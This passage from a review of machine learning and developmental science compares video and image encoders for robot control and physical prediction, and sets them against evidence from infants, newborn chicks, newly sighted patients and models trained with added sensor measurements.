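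This result conflicts with DexWM's, where DINOv2 did better than V-JEPA 2. In each study, the researchers had designed their system around the winning encoder's family, so compatibility with the other components may explain part of the disagreement.

Training the predictor on video helped about as much as changing the encoder. Zhang and colleagues first trained it on robot videos with written instructions but no record of the robot's actions. This raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 79.3% to 91.5%, while much longer training on the task demonstrations alone raised it only to 81.6%. On a real two-armed robot, average success on two tasks rose from 45% to 80%.

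Some of this gain probably came from language. The largest improvement on LIBERO-Plus, from 65% to 95%, was on tasks with reworded instructions, and the training videos had supplied many new instructions. But success also rose by about 10 points when the camera moved and by 12 when the robot started in a different position, and the new instructions are unlikely to explain those improvements.

### Video generators and image-text models

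Another approach is to train a complete video generator to control a robot. The main alternative starts from a model trained on images and text. Zhang and colleagues report results for both kinds of policy, but they did not match the models for size or earlier training.

| Policy | Starting point | Parameters | Earlier training on robot actions | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | Video generator | 6 billion | No | 51.5 |
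| ImageWAM | Image-editing model | 4.5 billion | No | 83.1 |
| StarVLA-π | Image-text model | 7.8 billion | No | 77.0 |
| π0.5 | Image-text model | 3.3 billion | Yes | 80.7 |

FastWAM scored 97.6% on the original LIBERO, so its weakness appears mainly when conditions change. On the real robot, it succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts at clearing a table and 7 of 20 at putting saucers in a rack, compared with 17 and 10 for π0.5. π0.5's earlier training on robot actions could explain that gap. StarVLA-π had no such training, which makes it a fairer comparison on LIBERO-Plus, though it is larger than FastWAM.

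One generator-based policy is too little evidence to tell whether generators are a worse starting point in general. But the results show that large-scale training on video does not by itself make a robot more adaptable, since ImageWAM, which started from a model for editing still images, beat FastWAM by more than 30 points.

### Which features reveal actions

In *What Makes Video World Model Latents Action-Relevant*, Yeom, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained probes to estimate the robot's actions from the encoders' features. The probes estimated seven numbers for each action: three for the gripper's change of position, three for its rotation and one for its opening. The researchers then trained the encoders to make this information easier to read, by having a small network estimate the action from the features of two successive frames. After this training, they repeated the test with new probes.

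The score is $R^2$, the share of variation in the actions that the probe explains. A probe that always predicts the average action scores about 0. These results come from four LIBERO tasks left out of training.

| Encoder | Learned from | Frozen | After training on actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Video | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| VideoMAE | Video | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Web-DINO | Photographs | −0.01 | 0.16 |
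| SigLIP 2 | Captioned photographs | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Rotation accounts for much of the difference between the encoders. To test whether the gains came simply from extra training, Yeom and colleagues trained other copies with shuffled actions that didn't match the frames. With these shuffled actions, V-JEPA 2 scored only 0.18. Across all 26 tasks left out of training, correct pairing gave V-JEPA 2 an advantage of 0.84 over shuffled pairing, compared with 0.58 for VideoMAE and 0.10 for Web-DINO.

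The evidence for the frozen encoders is much weaker. When Yeom and colleagues tested them on all 26 tasks, V-JEPA 2's score fell from 0.45 to −0.01 and VideoMAE's from 0.47 to −0.19. A video-trained encoder may therefore be a better starting point for learning about actions, even if actions can't be read from it across tasks before further training.

The probe uses averaged features, which may disadvantage image encoders, as in Han and colleagues' forward-or-backward test. On CALVIN, another robot benchmark, image encoders reached 0.77 to 0.81 after training on actions. Yeom and colleagues suggest that CALVIN's four fixed environments let a probe infer actions from the scene's appearance.

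Being able to read actions from an encoder's features did not reliably lead to a better robot policy. Yeom and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 to match the features of different encoders while learning their tasks. On long tasks with objects in new positions, matching the action-trained V-JEPA 2 raised success from 8% to 23%, and matching Web-DINO raised it to 14%. Across all the changed conditions, however, the version matched to V-JEPA 2 succeeded 67.5% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the original training method. Each figure comes from a single training run, so even the gain for new positions is uncertain.

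## Learning from the visual experience of infants and animals

Infants expect hidden objects to persist by two to four months of age, according to the timeline that Riochet and colleagues compiled. An infant awake for ten hours a day has had about 1,200 hours of visual experience by four months, roughly a thousandth of the video used to train V-JEPA 2. If infants learn such physical expectations rather than being born with them, they are the best evidence that a learner can acquire them from little experience.

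The difference in hours alone is not conclusive. Garrido and colleagues' V-JEPA did fairly well on the original IntPhys after training on only 128 hours of video, although the training repeated each hour many times. Infants and models also differ in what they see and what else they can do.

### Whether infants learn that objects persist

Kellman and Arterberry (2006) trace one side of the dispute to the philosopher George Berkeley, who argued in 1709 that visual sensations form a coherent world only after people learn to connect them with one another and with touch and action. Most psychologists accepted some version of this view for much of the twentieth century. The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget observed that infants younger than eight or nine months don't search for hidden objects, and concluded that object permanence doesn't develop until that age.

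Searching for a hidden object requires skilled hands as well as an expectation that the object is still there. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, later researchers measured where infants looked instead, and found signs of object permanence much earlier than Piaget had.

Motion matters in some of these early abilities. In one experiment, four-month-olds watched a rod move from side to side behind a box that hid its middle. They later looked longer at two short rods with a gap between them than at one complete rod, which suggests that they had perceived a single object behind the box. Kellman, Spelke and Short (1986), in *Infant Perception of Object Unity from Translatory Motion in Depth*, describe this as perceiving unity from the shared movement of the visible ends. Infants of that age did not perceive this unity when the rod was still. A moving rod covers and uncovers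 the background, which helps show that its two ends are at the same distance. A photograph lacks this cue. But the infants could see part of the rod throughout, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about objects that disappear completely.

An early ability need not be innate, since a four-month-old has had four months to learn. Determining whether it is innate or learned requires controlling everything the learner sees, which is impossible with children. Researchers have instead recorded part of what children see and trained models on it, or raised animals in artificial surroundings.

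### V-JEPA trained on children's head-camera video

In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) asked whether V-JEPA would learn more physics from a child's view of the world than from internet video. They used SAYCam, which contains 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The recordings show ordinary life at home, such as crawling, sitting and being held.

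Su and colleagues set aside a fifth of each child's video to monitor training, which left about 378 hours to learn from. They trained the model for 12,000 steps instead of the original 60,000 because the collection was small. They compared it with three existing models on the 506 main pairs of IntPhys 2, a benchmark in which something always blocks the view for a while.

| Model | Training material | Hours of video | Correct pairs |
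|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | SAYCam | 472 | 50% |
| VideoMAE | SAYCam | A few hundred | 53% |
| V-JEPA | Sample of HowTo100M tutorials | 128 | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | Large mix of videos and photographs | 1.73 million | 52% |

People scored 96%. Su and colleagues conclude that changing the amount and kind of visual data may not be enough for a system to learn intuitive physics. They suggest that children may learn by relating what they see to their own movements. They recommend new model designs and training on first-person video that includes records of action and other senses.

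The scores aren't reliable enough to rank the four models. With 506 pairs, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, and each is the best result from several context lengths. SAYCam contains about 0.03% as much video as V-JEPA 2's training set (the paper gives 0.01%), but "similar performance" with so much less data means little when both models are near chance.

This is also the main objection to using the result as evidence about children. If a model fails the test even after 1.73 million hours of video, we can't tell from a failure after 472 hours what those 472 hours lack. The cause could be something the models share, such as a short memory or a predictor that loses track of hidden objects. A useful test would be one that a model can pass after training on other video. The original IntPhys would qualify, because the V-JEPA trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored well above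 chance on it.

Results on the easier continuity pairs that Xu and Cai used are inconclusive. A model trained on children's head-camera video scored well above chance on them, but largely because of prediction errors away from the impossible event.

SAYCam also misses the period that matters most for object permanence, because the recordings begin at six months, and by then infants already expect hidden objects to persist. They cover only two hours a week, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that the collection is far smaller than a child's actual visual experience. Their proposal about action may be right, but the experiment did not compare training with and without action.

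### Chicks raised with smooth and abrupt motion

Chicks make much stricter experiments possible because they can hatch in darkness, walk within days and spend their first days in a chamber where every visible object is virtual. They also imprint: they become attached to an object they see early in life and try to stay near it. Researchers can therefore tell what a chick recognises by watching which of two displays it approaches.

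Wood (2016), in *A smoothness constraint on the development of object recognition*, raised some chicks with virtual objects that moved smoothly and others with objects that moved non-smoothly. The chicks that saw smooth motion learned to recognise colours, shapes and combinations of the two, while the others were severely impaired in their ability to recognise objects.

An earlier study, *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, reports that chicks recognised objects better after seeing them turn smoothly at 24 images a second than abruptly at one image a second. The result was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and the smoothly turning objects also turned through 60 degrees instead of 30, so those chicks had seen more of each object.

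Another experiment controlled for this by showing both groups of chicks the same set of images. One group saw successive views of one object, while the other saw sequences that jumped from one object to another. Most chicks in the second group failed to recognise familiar images even after more than 100 hours with them.

These experiments are the closest animal counterpart to training on separate photographs, but they test recognition, which image-trained models already do very well. DINOv2 learns to recognise objects without motion, by matching altered versions of the same photograph. Successive views of a moving object may play the same role for a chick as those altered versions do for DINOv2. The experiments also don't test whether chicks learn the direction of time, since smooth motion is still smooth when reversed.

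Models can learn from a chick's limited view too. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) describes models that learned to give similar features to images close together in time. The models trained on simulated views from the chicks' chambers, which contained only one object, and a probe could then use their features to recognise that object from new angles. Artificial agents that also had to control their own movement did much worse, so giving a model a simulated body is evidently not enough. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), 87% of the chicks but only 5% of the agents learned to recognise their object across new views.

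Lemaire (2020), in *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*, tried to repeat a finding that chicks prefer slowly rotating objects to fast ones. With objects similar to those in the original study, the chicks strongly preferred the fast ones. This weakens the idea that chicks need slow motion, but it doesn't contradict the smoothness experiments, because a fast object can move smoothly.

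Chicks can also recognise a shape from motion alone. In *Mom's shadow*, newly hatched chicks recognised familiar shapes in patterns of random dots that looked like a solid object only when the dots moved. Upadhyay and colleagues' videos of moving noise test a similar ability, and V-JEPA 2 and DINOv3 performed near chance on them.

### Chicks and hidden objects

The chick experiments suggest that object permanence is not learned by watching. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised eight chicks for four days with a single virtual object and nothing for it to move behind, so the chicks had never seen an object disappear behind another one and come back.

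In the tests, two screens rose from the floor on either side of the object. Either the object moved behind one of them, or one screen moved over to the object, hid it and carried it back. During the next minute, all eight chicks spent more time near the screen hiding the object when the object had moved behind it, and seven did so when the screen had moved to the object. The preference was weak in the second minute. Each chick completed more than 700 trials, so the results for individual birds are reliable even though there were only eight.

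The trials with a moving screen resemble Xie and Alanwar's test with a ball in a moving box, which V-JEPA 2's predictor failed. A chick could succeed with a fairly simple rule, such as approaching whatever last covered the object, but it would still have to remember which screen that was.

Wood and colleagues then raised eight more chicks in worlds where an object repeatedly went behind one of two screens. For four of the chicks, it always came out from behind the same screen, and for the other four, from behind the opposite one, as though it had teleported while hidden. Both patterns were equally predictable, and the chicks saw thousands of examples.

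When the screens stayed up, all eight chicks went to the screen that the object had gone behind. A learner that relied only on how often events occurred would have gone to the opposite screen in the unnatural world. The test measures where the chicks walk, not what they expect, so they might have learned the pattern and still been unable to resist following the object to where it disappeared. Either way, their experience with hidden objects did not change their behaviour.

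Wood and colleagues conclude that object permanence develops before hatching. They note that later experience can still affect it, because chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from place to place have impaired object permanence. In their account, chicks need to see continuous motion but don't need to see hidden objects reappear.

Visual abilities that develop before hatching may still be learned rather than innate. Before birth, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina, and a brain could learn from these moving patterns without any light. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, tested this idea on models with little built-in visual structure. They generated 160,000 images of simulated retinal waves, with settings based on chicks, and trained the models to produce similar features for images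 that occurred within 300 milliseconds of one another.

The models' early layers became sensitive to edges and their later layers to shapes, and each successive layer responded to a larger part of the picture. Newborn visual systems have all three features, and the untrained models had none. Pandey and colleagues did not test the models on hidden objects, so prenatal learning of object permanence remains a hypothesis. If it is correct, the usual choice between innate knowledge and learning from what one sees omits learning before birth.

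The results from chicks may also not apply to people. Chicks have to follow their mother soon after hatching, while human infants can't walk for about a year, so evolution may have prepared the two species differently.

### People who gain sight late

Surgeons can sometimes give sight to people who have been blind since early childhood, so researchers can observe visual learning in people old enough to answer questions. Project Prakash provides such treatment in India and studies how the patients' vision develops. According to *Restoring Vision through "Project Prakash"*, a summary of the work, motion is crucial to how these patients divide a scene into separate objects, and it also helps them learn rules that they can later use with still images.

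The second finding is relevant to what can be learned from still images. A photograph of a cow in front of a fence contains many edges, and a newly sighted person may not know which belong together. If the cow walks, its parts move together while the fence stays still. In this account, a person who sees enough such examples could learn which colours and contours usually belong to one object, and then use this knowledge when nothing moves, as in a photograph.

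*Motion perception*, a review of how the ability develops, notes that the researchers in the main study had no firm proof that their patients had been completely blind from birth. The patients could also walk around and touch things, so they had new information besides motion to connect with what they saw.

The review also describes M.M., who lost his sight at age three and regained it 40 years later. He did well on many motion tasks, such as recognising a moving body, despite severe difficulties with other visual tasks. His case suggests that the ability to use motion is robust once it has developed, but he had three years of normal vision in which to develop it.

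Motion may also help with social cues. *Head turning is an effective cue for gaze following* describes an experiment in which 23 children treated for cataracts present from birth saw a picture of a man looking to one side. This did not make them any faster to touch a balloon on that side, although they could see well enough to detect the man's eyes. The same cue did speed up 57 children with normal vision, even when the pictures were blurred. A turning head was an effective cue, as the paper's title indicates.

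People may be able to learn to separate objects without sight. Reich and Amedi (2015), in *'Visual' parsing can be taught quickly without visual experience during critical periods*, trained adults who had been blind from birth to use a device that turns images into sounds. After about 70 hours, participants could pick out individual flat and solid objects. Training can therefore provide some of what natural visual experience normally does.

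### Touch, gaze and sound

Most video models learn from fixed recordings, with no control over the camera and no sense of touch. Berkeley would have expected this to be a serious handicap. Lab Manager's *Study Proves Vision and Touch Are Linked at Birth* reports a recent finding that chicks kept in darkness for 24 hours with either a smooth or a bumpy cube recognised it when they first saw it, which suggests that chicks may not need much practice to connect touch with sight. A model trained only on video has no experience of touch and no built-in link between the two senses.

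Children also choose where to look, which a head camera records only roughly. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) measures the effect of gaze by training models on small areas cut from first-person video. When the areas followed the toddlers' gaze, a probe on the models' features recognised objects with 86.3% accuracy, compared with 73.6% when the areas were chosen at random. Areas that followed adults' gaze gave 85.1%, so looking at relevant things seems to matter more than looking at them as a toddler does. The order of experience may also matter. Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective* reports that visual change in infants' head-camera video goes from slow to fast as they develop, and that training models in this order improves later recognition. Both results concern object recognition, so it is unclear whether the same changes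 would improve physical expectations.

Sound can carry physical information that a picture lacks, such as what an object is made of. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026) introduces IntPhys-X, a set of matched possible and impossible events that a model can tell apart only using both sound and sight. Earlier tests of this kind used video alone, so they could not show whether hearing a collision helps a model understand it.

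### Adding sensor readings to video

*Time-JEPA* comes closer to testing Su and colleagues' suggestion by adding measurements of movement to video training. It further trained V-JEPA 2.1 on video of driving, robots handling objects, and people moving. Each video was paired with measurements taken over time, such as a car's speed, the positions of a robot's joints, or the angles of a person's limbs.

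The model still learns to predict the features of hidden patches. A small additional network also has to estimate the measurements from the encoder's features at each moment. Training minimises

$L = L_{\text{JEPA}} + \lambda L_{\text{time}}$

where the first term is the usual prediction error, the second is the error in the estimated measurements, and $\lambda$ is 0.1 or 0.2. The developers remove the additional network after training, so the finished model receives only video. A control model trained on the same videos without the measurements shows what the numbers add.

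| Test | V-JEPA 2.1 | Further training on video | Video and measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in a car's path | 4.42 m | 3.93 m | 1.80 m |
| Error in how fast a robot's hand moves from its shoulder | 5.52 cm/s | 5.37 cm/s | 2.29 cm/s |
| Error in the distance between the ends of a limb | 6.88 cm | 6.82 cm | 4.62 cm |
| Correct pairs on GRASP | 50.7% | 55.6% | 57.8% |

The first three rows come from probes tested under conditions similar to those in training. The measurements reduced the errors in these rows by about a third to more than half, but added only 2.2 points on GRASP's possible and impossible videos, where further training on video alone had added 4.9 points. It is evidently much easier to teach a model how fast something moves in this way than to teach it what should happen next.

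Even the gain of 2.2 points is uncertain. GRASP has 2,048 pairs, but each version of the model came from a single run of further training, and another run might give a different result. On a test of whether two simulated objects would touch, the measurements barely changed accuracy when the probe had trained on all seven kinds of scene. They raised accuracy by 2.9 points when the probe was tested on a kind left out of its training, which suggests some benefit in unfamiliar situations.

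Time-JEPA's measurements are also a poor substitute for a child's own actions. They describe how a car, a robot or a person moved, and the model never chooses a movement to find out what will happen. An infant who drops a spoon repeatedly can change the height, the spoon or the surface below. To test whether this control matters, researchers would need to give two models the same video and measurements but let only one choose the actions that produced them.
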